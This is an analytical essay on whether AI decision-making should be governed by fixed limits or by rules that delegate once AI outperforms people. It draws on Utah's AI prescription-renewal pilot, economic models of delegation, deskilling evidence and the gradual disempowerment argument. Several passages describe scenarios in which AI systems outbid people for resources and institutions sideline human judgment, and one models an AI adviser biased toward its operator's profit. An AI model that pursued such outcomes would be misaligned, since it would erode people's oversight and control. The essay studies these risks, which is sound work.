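# Fixed limits on delegating decisions to AI, and rules that delegate once AI performs better, under competition

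## The two kinds of rule and the loss of human influence they are meant to prevent

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Societies can govern it with two kinds of rule. A fixed limit, or bright-line rule, bars delegating a class of decisions however well the AI performs. A performance-contingent rule permits delegation once the AI meets or beats a stated standard, usually the performance of the people who do the job now. The choice between them matters to anyone worried about gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

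When a prescription runs out for a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years, somebody has to decide whether to allow another 90 days. Under a fixed limit, a doctor always decides. The doctor may consult software, but still makes the decision even if the software is better at spotting drug interactions. Under a performance-contingent rule, the system decides once its error rate is below the doctors', and no doctor needs to look after that point.

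Since about the start of 2026, Utah has been testing something close to the second of these. State and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements for a company called Doctronic, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check after it is sent. They then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, gave the first threshold as 250 prescriptions per class of medicine, which would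 extend the early checking considerably. The system may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and asked the state in April to suspend it. The board wrote that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who keep refilling without one can stay on an outdated drug for years. Its reasons all concern safety, though the requirement sounds like a fixed limit, and it closed the letter by offering to help find safe uses of AI in medicine. An objection on safety grounds lasts only while the machine's record is poor or unknown, whereas a strict fixed limit would keep the doctor in place even after the machine had proved safer.

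The state's standard is also looser than it looks. It tests quality mainly by how often doctors agree with the system, and the schedule of benchmarks sets no pass mark for any of them. Agreement can show that a system matches doctors but not that it outperforms them, because a case where the system is right and the doctor wrong counts as a disagreement. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarised five months of results. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as lab results. This means that in roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the system would have gone ahead and the doctor would have paused. Agreement rates don't show whether the pause helped those patients.

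The number of extra errors a fixed limit causes depends on the performance gap, which is how much better the machine does the task than the people who would otherwise do it. Suppose, hypothetically, that doctors get 10 renewals wrong in every 1,000 and the system gets 4 wrong. In a state with a million renewals a year, requiring doctors to decide means 6,000 extra errors annually. If next year's system gets only 2 wrong, the same rule means 8,000 extra errors. A performance-contingent rule avoids these errors by handing the decision to the system. The resulting loss of human influence is much harder to count, and the best-known attempt to describe it is the gradual disempowerment argument.

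### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures mostly produce things that people want, or can at least live with, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The paper argues that a more important reason is that these systems need people in order to run.

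In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Businesses cater to people because people have money, which they have mainly because their work is useful. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have reason to educate the population and keep it reasonably willing to cooperate. Even a totalitarian state needs police officers, who can refuse orders. Ideas need people to hold them, so a belief system that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

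Nobody designed this protection, and competition can remove it. A firm that keeps close human oversight of its investments and supply chain falls behind a rival that lets AI run them. A government that relies on human analysts and officers worries about a neighbour that doesn't. Copying an AI system takes only computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Once people expect a machine to take over a task, fewer of them learn it, so the machine becomes more necessary than it would have been. People can lose influence this way even if no AI system seeks power, because everyone involved is responding to their own incentives.

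Work may begin to drift from human values well before AI replaces anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that human workers will probably face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants before they face it from autonomous AI. If those teams win because they work faster, even though their work fits human values less well, the drift will begin while people are still involved in the work.

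Laws can restrain companies and voters can restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels carry bad influence as readily as good. Their example is the tobacco industry's long campaign to shape both policy and public attitudes. They also think that fixing one system can weaken another. If AI takes most of the jobs and the government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, households have money, but the government no longer depends on what its citizens earn, while the citizens depend entirely on the government. Rentier states, which live largely on oil and similar revenues, already tend to answer less to their populations. This is the closest the argument comes to historical evidence, and it is only an analogy. A state that lives on oil still needs soldiers and civil servants, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace them as well as taxpayers.

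They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may well be richer than today but have a smaller share of influence. The economy booms, people live on investments or a basic income, and a growing part of economic activity serves the AI systems' own operations. Elections still take place, but politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The authors compare human culture in this scenario to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions flourish with modern tools but remain marginal within modern states.

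Absolute disempowerment is far worse. AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy by the usual measures. Culture becomes impossible for humans to follow, or works against them. The state treats human input as a source of error or a threat. The milder condition is harder to write rules for, because a society could go a long way into it while GDP rises, crime falls and services are better than ever.

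This argument is based on incentives. The authors propose measures that would test it, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI, but they don't offer a measured trend. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalled while machines were still clearly worse than people at many kinds of work, firms and governments would still need people, and most of the mechanism would never start.

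The loss of human influence doesn't depend on AI being hostile or even badly designed. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines AI that acts in people's best interests and judges better than they do. Past a tipping point, people get worse results by deciding for themselves, so they stop deciding and gradually lose the ability. He compares this to conservatorship, where a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't. His premise is that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. That is hard to accept for decisions about blood-pressure tablets but much easier to accept for voting, which suggests that the kind of decision people delegate matters as well as how many they delegate.

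### Why sensible handovers can add up badly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe control slipping away through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. Each handover brings a quick benefit, such as a shorter wait or a lower bill, while the harm builds up across many decisions and can't be traced to any one of them. Nobody loses political influence because a machine renewed a prescription, but each handover slightly reduces the need for people who can do the work, and with it their practice and bargaining power.

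A performance-contingent rule does not measure that loss. A regulator compares the system with doctors on prescription renewals, finds it as good, and lets it decide. Later the regulator makes the same comparison for another task. Every comparison can be correct, but nobody is responsible for tracking their combined effect. Doctronic's proposal to Utah, like an ordinary business plan, describes refills as an ideal place to start and names the management of chronic conditions and initial patient intake as other work its AI could take on. A fixed limit does cap the total loss, though crudely, because it keeps some decisions with people regardless of how the AI compares. It also blocks handovers that would have harmed no one.

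One objection to the concern about losing human influence is that people have handed tasks such as weaving and arithmetic to machines for centuries and, on the whole, ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI may be able to take those as well. If they are wrong, and there is always a next task that people do better, then many handovers that are each sensible are probably sensible in total too.

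People can delegate any number of decisions to AI without necessarily being disempowered. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On their definition, a loss of influence becomes an existential matter only when it is permanent and no realistic route back remains. The number of delegated decisions is therefore a weak measure of how good a rule is. It is more useful to look at what the rule leaves people able to do and what they would have to give up to do it.

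### Three tests for a rule

People have real authority when they control what happens, as opposed to having only the recognised right to decide. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a doctor has to approve every renewal. Doctors held back on about one in eleven of the system's recommendations, which is decent evidence that they were deciding and not just signing. Human control looks weaker in the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, warned that in pilots built this way human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The agreement also includes a promise not to pursue certain disciplinary rules against a clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, and who never deals with the patient. People have very little control over a renewal handled that way.

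**Can people undo a handover?** Utah's pilot is legally easy to end. Either the state office or the company can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, and it runs for twelve months with one possible extension of up to twelve more. When the state declined to suspend the pilot, officials stressed in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that each phase must show consistent safety before the next begins, and that they could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks. But undoing a handover also requires people who can take the work back. Hendrycks and colleagues compare deep reliance on AI to reliance on the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption, and they expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again. A small pilot is nowhere near that point, but if clinics across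 the state stopped employing anyone to handle renewals, the state could still cancel the agreement and there would be nobody to do the work.

The loss from a fixed limit is the performance gap between AI and humans multiplied by the number of decisions, plus whatever delay and expense human decision-makers add. Doctronic, which charges $4 a prescription renewal, argues in its proposal that this loss is large, because all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their area, and estimates of what missed medication costs American health care run from $100 billion to $300 billion a year. The company's best-known figure, that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 cases, comes from its own study of urgent care, not of renewing long-standing prescriptions. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy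 reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had heard of no serious safety incidents and did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. So nobody can yet put a figure on what Utah's patients would lose if a doctor always had to decide.

Performance-contingent rules also have drawbacks, since doctors must spend time generating the evidence and patients are harmed by any mistakes missed during testing. But the harm from a fixed limit can also lead people to evade it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder people will try to get around it, which is one reason they regard most limits on AI as stopgaps.

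## How delegation based on performance transfers decisions step by step

People have little reason to evade a rule that delegates based on performance, because it lets them hand over a decision as soon as the machine does the job well enough. The rule also avoids the extra errors that a fixed limit causes when the machine is better, as well as the delay and expense of human attention on work that doesn't need it. In a county with too few doctors, a patient whose tablets run out may get no renewal at all without an AI system.

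The rule also lets a regulator ask for results, both from doctors who claim that renewals need their judgment and from a company that claims its software is safer. If a critic finds a dangerous pattern of errors, both sides have already agreed that this is a reason to stop the handover. A hospital also can't pass decisions to a system worse than its own staff just because the system is cheaper, which is a real restraint in an industry that would otherwise automate on cost alone.

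### The steps of a handover

Before an AI system takes over a decision, someone has to choose how to measure its performance. For prescription renewals, the ideal measure would be harm to patients, but harm from an outdated drug can take years to appear. Regulators therefore use a measure available sooner, such as Utah's rate of agreement between doctors and the system. Anything the agreement rate leaves out has no influence on whether the system takes over.

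Someone also has to set the human baseline, the level of performance the AI must reach. A hurried doctor approving refills between appointments is easier to match than a pharmacist who reviews all of a patient's medicines, and a doctor working alone is easier to match than one with good software. A regulator could defend any of these baselines, and the choice can determine in advance whether the AI passes.

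The test has to be large enough to detect the mistakes that matter. In Utah, doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients and the next 1,000. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake in one renewal out of every 1,000, each patient has one renewal, and the doctors catch every mistake. Then there is a 78% chance that the first 250 renewals contain no serious mistake, and a 29% chance that all 1,250 contain none. A clean record over 1,250 renewals is good evidence that serious mistakes happen less often than about once in 400, but it can't show that the system is safer than a doctor who makes one in 1,000.

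After the handover, people check less. If Utah's programme grew to 10,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 5% of them, the bottom of the planned range, the same hypothetical system would make about ten serious mistakes a month, and the reviewers would see one every two months on average. Reviews at that rate would quickly reveal a dramatic decline in the system's performance, but could take a long time to reveal a slow one.

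A system with a good record then becomes the obvious candidate for related work, such as managing chronic conditions, which Doctronic has already suggested. Each extension needs a new measure and a new baseline. But doctors who no longer handle renewals see less of those patients' treatment, so they may do worse in the next comparison than they would have at the time of the first.

### Why a biased adviser can still be the better decision-maker

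Economists have a standard model of when to hand a decision to someone who is better informed but wants something slightly different. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) introduced the part about advice, and *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, works through its simplest version.

The right action is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The adviser knows the number, while the person in charge knows only the range. The person's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen action and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser wants an action higher than the right one by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias.

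For example, suppose the number is how long a patient can safely wait until the next check-up, from 0 (today) to 1 (a year from now). A company that earns money from renewals might prefer intervals that are a little too long. If *b* is 0.1, it wants every patient to wait 1.2 months longer than they should.

A person who decides without advice does best by choosing 0.5 every time, which gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the person delegates, the adviser chooses the right number plus 0.1, and the loss is 0.1 squared, or 0.010.

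The remaining option is to consult the adviser and then decide, but the adviser has a reason to exaggerate. Someone who believed every report would end up 0.1 too high, and routinely subtracting 0.1 would give the adviser a reason to add more. Crawford and Sobel proved that under these conditions the adviser can credibly report only which of a few intervals contains the number.

In Wolitzky's version, each interval has to be longer than the one below it by 4*b*. With *b* at 0.1, only two intervals fit, 0 to 0.3 and 0.3 to 1. The person chooses the midpoint of whichever interval the adviser reports, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows the number is exactly 0.3 wants the action to be 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so the adviser gains nothing by misreporting. An interval of length L comes up with probability L and leaves an average squared error of L²/12. The loss from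 consulting is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

On the check-up scale, the typical error (the square root of the loss) is 3.5 months for someone deciding alone, 2.1 months with consultation and 1.2 months with delegation. The same arithmetic for other levels of bias gives these average losses:

| Bias *b* | Deciding alone | Consulting | Delegating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
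| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, no second interval fits and the advice is worthless. Delegating still beats deciding alone until the bias reaches the square root of 1/12, about 0.29. This is because the adviser's own choices follow the truth at a fixed distance, even when nobody can rely on its reports.

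Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) showed that the person in charge does better by delegating than by consulting, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with that person's uncertainty. It also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Applied to AI, these results are a formal argument for handing over decisions to systems that don't quite share our aims, and even for dropping human sign-off.

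The argument depends on the model's assumption that actions lie on a sliding scale, but a prescription renewal is closer to a yes-or-no choice. A doctor who knows nothing about the case and always follows the system's recommendation gets the same results as one who delegates, so keeping the doctor doesn't reduce accuracy. If the doctor knows something the system doesn't, such as a missing lab result, consulting the system may work better than delegating to it.

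*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official filters the reports in a way that makes honest reporting easier, and for some levels of disagreement the minister does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it.

The person in charge can also delegate with a ceiling. Letting the adviser choose any number up to 0.9 reduces the loss at a bias of 0.1 from 0.010 to about 0.009. The ceiling matters only when the right number is above 0.8, because the adviser would otherwise choose a number above 0.9. The gain is small, but even in the model most favourable to delegation, the best arrangement includes a fixed limit. Utah's ban on renewing controlled substances has a similar structure.

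The model also obscures a problem that matters for gradual disempowerment. When people consult, their errors cancel out on average. In the example, they choose 0.15 three times in ten and 0.65 seven times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the right answers. When they delegate, all the errors are in the same direction and the average action is 0.6. Across a population, patients would wait an average of 7.2 months between check-ups when the right average is 6.

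Each patient does better under delegation because the typical error is smaller, but the system as a whole has moved to where the adviser wants it. A society that delegated thousands of kinds of decision to advisers with similar biases could have less control over its overall direction, even though each decision was more accurate.

### Bias that drifts and skills that fade

The model assumes everyone knows the size of the bias, but measuring it in practice requires knowing the right answer, and the adviser is useful because nobody else knows it. Suppose the person in charge knows only that the adviser is equally likely to lean 0.3 too high or 0.3 too low. The bias averages zero, but the expected loss from delegating is 0.09, which is worse than deciding alone. Testing helps because it reduces uncertainty about the bias.

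But a test measures the system as it was on the day of testing. Companies update their models and change how they charge, and either change can shift the bias after the last full review. A firm that charges for each renewal has a lasting incentive to prefer a system that renews readily, even if nobody there intends to put patients at risk.

The human baseline can also change. Suppose doctors in regular practice have an average loss of 0.005 on the check-up decision. A system with a bias of 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025, so the regulator correctly hands the decision over. Over the next few years the doctors get out of practice and their loss rises to 0.030, while the system's bias drifts up to 0.10 and its loss to 0.010. The system's loss is now four times what it was when it passed the test and twice what the doctors' loss was then. The regulator repeats the comparison, finds that the system's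 loss is a third of the doctors', and leaves it in charge. Patients now get worse decisions than they did before the handover, even though both comparisons were correct.

These numbers are invented, and how quickly human skill fades has to be measured. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. From then on, the examination date determined whether the tool was used, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

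The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced specialists who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

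The result is alarming, but the study can't establish that AI caused the decline. It was observational and had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The centres also carried out many more examinations in total after the tool arrived, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Three months is short, and the study doesn't show whether the doctors' performance recovered with practice. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the tool, which would probably be easier to fix.

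If the decline is real, whether an AI system passes can depend on when the regulator measures the doctors' baseline. A system that found adenomas in 25% of examinations would fall short of these doctors' detection rate from before the tool arrived but exceed their rate three months later.

### A company that doubled its output

Delegation can also spread to tasks that nobody set out to hand over. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which a colleague traditionally checks before it is merged into the product.

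Output reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the starting level. AI caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

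Even that figure is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, and some stricter methods gave much smaller effects. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would see.

The measure worked about as well as a measure of output can. He and his colleagues found little sign that developers were gaming the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

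It missed the change in who checked the code. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, so some of the remaining human review may have been nominal.

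The company kept up with the extra code by letting work bypass its human reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically. AI also took over much of the reviewing, because faster code writing had made reviewing the bottleneck. He and colleagues point out that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers. A manager who strictly applied a performance-based rule to both tasks would have asked for evidence of how well AI reviews code before delegating that task, and would probably have had to accept slower growth in output while waiting.

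The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers merged roughly the same share of all pull requests as before. Much of the old human review may have been unnecessary. He and colleagues read these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss defects, outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. Any harm from thinner review would most likely appear there, and only later.

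### Where the rule breaks down

Code review catches mistakes, but it also teaches developers about parts of the product they didn't write. An AI system that caught as many defects as a human reviewer would pass a test based on defects, but the company would lose that learning if the system replaced the reviewer. Similarly, a patient renewing a prescription sometimes mentions a new symptom to the doctor. Nobody sets a benchmark for these benefits because they were by-products of people doing the work.

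Regulators can repair some of this by measuring more. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output, and that they decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Those targets would have exposed the shift at the software company within months. But people can only measure goals they have thought of, and each added target makes handovers slower and more expensive, which weakens one of the rule's main attractions. Measuring an irreversible mistake afterwards doesn't help, which is one argument for a fixed limit.

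Those who want the handover can also influence the choice of measure. The chief technology officer who wanted the productivity gain chose how to count it, and Doctronic produced its own accuracy figure. This can bias the results even when everyone is honest. The organisation that wants the handover usually has the data and money to run a test, which patients and junior staff lack, and it tests what it expects its system to do well. A rule that delegates based on evidence therefore gives a lot of power to whoever produces the evidence, which is often the seller.

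The most serious gap is that the usual sequence ends without a step for returning decisions to people. In principle, a system that falls below the human standard should lose the job, but that standard falls as people stop practising, and institutions adapt to the new arrangement. Krook expects that once machines make important decisions, institutions will come to resist human decision-making, because their procedures will favour the faster and more accurate option. A doctor who wanted to take renewals back would then have to argue for a service that is slower and, by then, probably worse.

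*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes the same loop in government. Each time officials bypass human judgment to save time, the institution gets worse at exercising it, which makes the next bypass more reasonable. People keep formal authority, including the vote, while real authority moves elsewhere. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, and ordinary safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. The simulation is illustrative, so these timelines carry little weight, but the reasoning behind the delay is more useful. Procedures for contesting a decision work only while somebody still knows enough to contest it.

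Utah's pilot is better designed than most in this respect because its agreement expires, so someone will have to make a new decision to continue the handover. That is a stronger protection than a right to cancel that nobody may ever use. But expiry alone doesn't preserve the option of going back to doctors. That would also require some doctors to keep deciding prescription renewals without seeing the system's answer, and the state to keep a record of how well doctors did before the handover.

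Doing this need not add many errors. In the earlier hypothetical state, requiring doctors to decide every renewal meant 6,000 extra errors a year. If doctors alone decided a random 5% of renewals, there would be about 300. The state would have a current human baseline and a group of people able to take the work back. But patients in that 5% would get worse care for the sake of everyone else's security, and the clinics employing those doctors would pay for something their competitors could skip.

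## How a fixed limit works and what justifies it

Reserving a random 5% of renewals for doctors would be a small fixed limit, because those decisions would stay with people however well the system performed. The patients who got worse care as a result could fairly ask what they received in return. Some defences of fixed limits are based on how people behave around a simple line rather than a threshold that somebody has to measure. Others are based on the view that some decisions belong to people or are irreversible.

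### Why a simple line can hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't agree on a plan beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places would do as well, but Grand Central works because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called this kind of solution a focal point.

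He thought limits in war can work the same way. In Europe during the Second World War, neither side used poison gas on the battlefield, although both had it. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking to each other, but with "some gas" each side would have to guess how much the other would tolerate, where and against whom.

Suppose a state lets an AI system renew prescriptions if its estimated error rate is below 1%. A company whose system scores 1.1% will point out, correctly, that nothing special happens at 1%. If the state moves the threshold to 1.2%, the next company can make the same point. A rule that a doctor decides every renewal has no threshold to adjust. Breaking it means letting AI decide some renewals when it previously decided none, and a pharmacist or a journalist can usually notice that without any test data.

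A line becomes focal through habit and shared expectation, even if its two sides differ little. Schelling observed that a small nuclear bomb might do less damage than a large conventional raid, yet people treat the boundary between them as important. A line can therefore survive doubts about its logic, but a new one has little habit or expectation to support it. For example, people already expect doctors to prescribe, but they have no settled expectation about whether software may draft a treatment plan that a nurse then releases.

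Small concessions can also change what people believe about whoever made the rule. Bénabou and Tirole (2004) modelled this for individuals in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. The working-paper version gives diets, exercise regimens and "moral or religious precepts" as examples of such rules. In their model, people are unsure how much willpower they have, and they remember what they did better than why they did it. A man who breaks his diet after a terrible day will remember a month later that he broke it, but the terrible day will have faded. He concludes that he is the kind of person who breaks diets, which gives him less reason to hold out next time, so each lapse matters beyond the one slice of cake.

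Institutions can lose track of motives too. When officials leave, the file may show only that the office once granted an exception. The analogy is loose, because an office can write down its reasons, and courts do so partly to keep exceptions narrow. But a company asking for the next waiver has a strong incentive to cite the last one and leave out what was special about it.

Lawyers have long debated a similar choice, between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes them by when their content is decided. Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or jury decides what a standard requires afterwards. Because rules take more work to write and less to apply, they suit situations that come up often and look alike.

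By that reasoning, a rule suits a million near-identical renewals a year, but that doesn't settle which rule to use. "A doctor decides" is a rule, and so is "the system decides for patients under 65 who take one of these 40 drugs", which is just as easy to apply. The usual test, whether the AI performs at least as well as a doctor, is closer to a standard, because somebody has to work out later what "as well" means and for which patients. Utah's agreement sets benchmarks but no pass marks, so it leaves nearly all of that open.

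A fixed limit also prevents a good test result from reopening the question of whether to delegate. Under a rule that delegates once AI performs better, a company can return every year with new evidence, and it may need to pass only once, since these rules usually have no step for returning decisions to people. Suppose a regulator's tests wrongly pass an inadequate system 5% of the time. A company that applies every year for ten years with such a system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, if the errors are independent. A fixed limit protects the public from lucky results and from companies with large testing budgets, but it also shuts out a company whose system really is better.

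### The gain from binding oneself

One might object that a sensible regulator could refuse the bad handovers and accept the good ones. Economists used to think about monetary policy this way. According to Fischer (1988), until 1977 letting officials choose seemed better than any rule, because a government could always adopt the policy a rule required if it liked that policy.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed what was wrong with that. One of its examples is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. In a version with invented numbers, the houses are worth $5 million more to their owners than houses elsewhere, floods would do $30 million of damage to them, and levees that prevent the damage cost $20 million. Once the houses are standing, a government that wants the best outcome builds the levees, because $20 million is less than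 $30 million. The owners know this, so they build. Society spends $20 million to gain $5 million, even though the government made the best choice in the situation it faced.

A law against building on the flood plain helps, whereas announcing that there will be no levees doesn't, since everyone can see that the government will change its mind once people have built there. More generally, what people do today depends on what they expect officials to do tomorrow. Officials who wait until tomorrow to choose the best policy take today's behaviour as given, and so they ignore how expectations about their choice shaped that behaviour. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) describes this as a problem of time consistency. It can arise even when officials are well informed and not "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it.

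Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is efficient, but inventors who expected that would have invested less money in inventing.

The flood plain problem also arises when delegating to AI. A medical student choosing a specialty looks ahead twenty years. If she expects regulators to hand over each task as soon as a machine does it better, she will avoid the specialties that seem likely to be handed over next. By the time the regulator compares doctors with the machine, those specialties have few doctors, and the ones who remain are overstretched. Handing over the work may then be the right choice, but the result may be worse than if the regulator had credibly promised that doctors would keep doing it.

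The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Kydland and Prescott assume that everybody agrees on what society wants, while people disagree about how much it is worth to keep doctors who can do a job that a machine does better. Training those doctors takes years of talented people's lives. If the skill turns out not to matter, the promise will have wasted those years, and students who would otherwise have chosen another career would have been right to do so.

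Their argument also favours rules in general over case-by-case judgment, not bans in particular. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* separates rules that force the same action in all circumstances from rules that set out in advance how to respond to different ones. A performance-contingent rule can be of the second type. A state could commit today to the exact error rate at which it will hand over renewals, which would stop officials from lowering the bar under pressure. But every student would then know that the job is due to end, so the specialty might empty sooner than it would under discretion.

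Fixed limits do better on Kydland and Prescott's closing practical advice. They think rules in a democracy should probably be simple and easy to understand, so that everyone can see when an official departs from them. They also suggest making rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could pass monetary and tax rules that take effect only after two years. A majority might also choose a constitution that limits its own power. In their example, workers who control the government give up the right to seize capital, because people then save and invest more, which raises wages.

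A fixed limit depends heavily on the procedure for changing it, as Utah shows. The law already kept AI programs from handling prescriptions, but one state office could waive the state's part of that limit before the medical board knew of the plan. If the change had required a two-year delay or a vote in the legislature, the debate would have happened before AI programs were given the task.

### The religious argument: some judgments need a person

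Schelling, Kydland and Prescott justify a limit as a useful device, so anyone who found a better device could drop the limit. The Catholic Church defends certain limits on grounds that don't depend on how well machines perform. Leo XIV (2026) set out this case in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical. Encyclicals are among the most authoritative forms of Catholic teaching. According to the Australian Catholic University's *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, the Vatican released the encyclical on 25 May 2026 but dated it 15 May. That is the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter responding to the Industrial Revolution.

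Leo calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" in one of his headings, but in paragraph 198 he concludes that it is not permissible to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He is responding to the argument, which many people find persuasive, that machines could make moral judgments more consistently than humans do. Two judges may give the same offender different sentences, for example, and a machine might not. Leo denies that greater consistency would matter, because moral judgment "cannot be reduced to calculation" and involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. The USCCB, the conference of Catholic bishops in the United States, quotes this passage in its discussion of autonomous weapons.

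An apology may help illustrate Leo's argument. A machine can write a better apology than most people can, but if nobody is sorry, the injured person hasn't received one, because an apology depends partly on who is speaking. Leo claims that, in the same way, a machine can't make a decision to take a life, well or badly. It can only produce something with the same outward result. If he is right, a growing performance gap means people give up more by refusing to delegate such decisions, but it has no bearing on whether they should delegate them.

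The argument is open to several objections. Consistency is arguably part of recognising someone as a person, and a prisoner who gets two extra years because of the judge's mood has hardly been recognised as one. A critic could therefore say that Leo sets aside one of the things that respect requires. Also, if human decisions kill more innocent people than a machine's would, the extra deaths result from keeping the judgment human, and nobody asked the victims to accept that risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a wrongful death at human hands is a lesser wrong than one caused by a machine, which evidence can't settle.

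The limit's scope is puzzling too. If moral judgment always needs a person, that reason seems to cover reversible decisions as well, such as suspending a pupil or stopping a benefit. A limit on irreversible decisions alone may make sense because a person can reconsider the reversible ones, so somebody with a conscience can still make the final decision. But that works only if someone does reconsider, and in the last phase of Utah's pilot, doctors would look at only a small sample.

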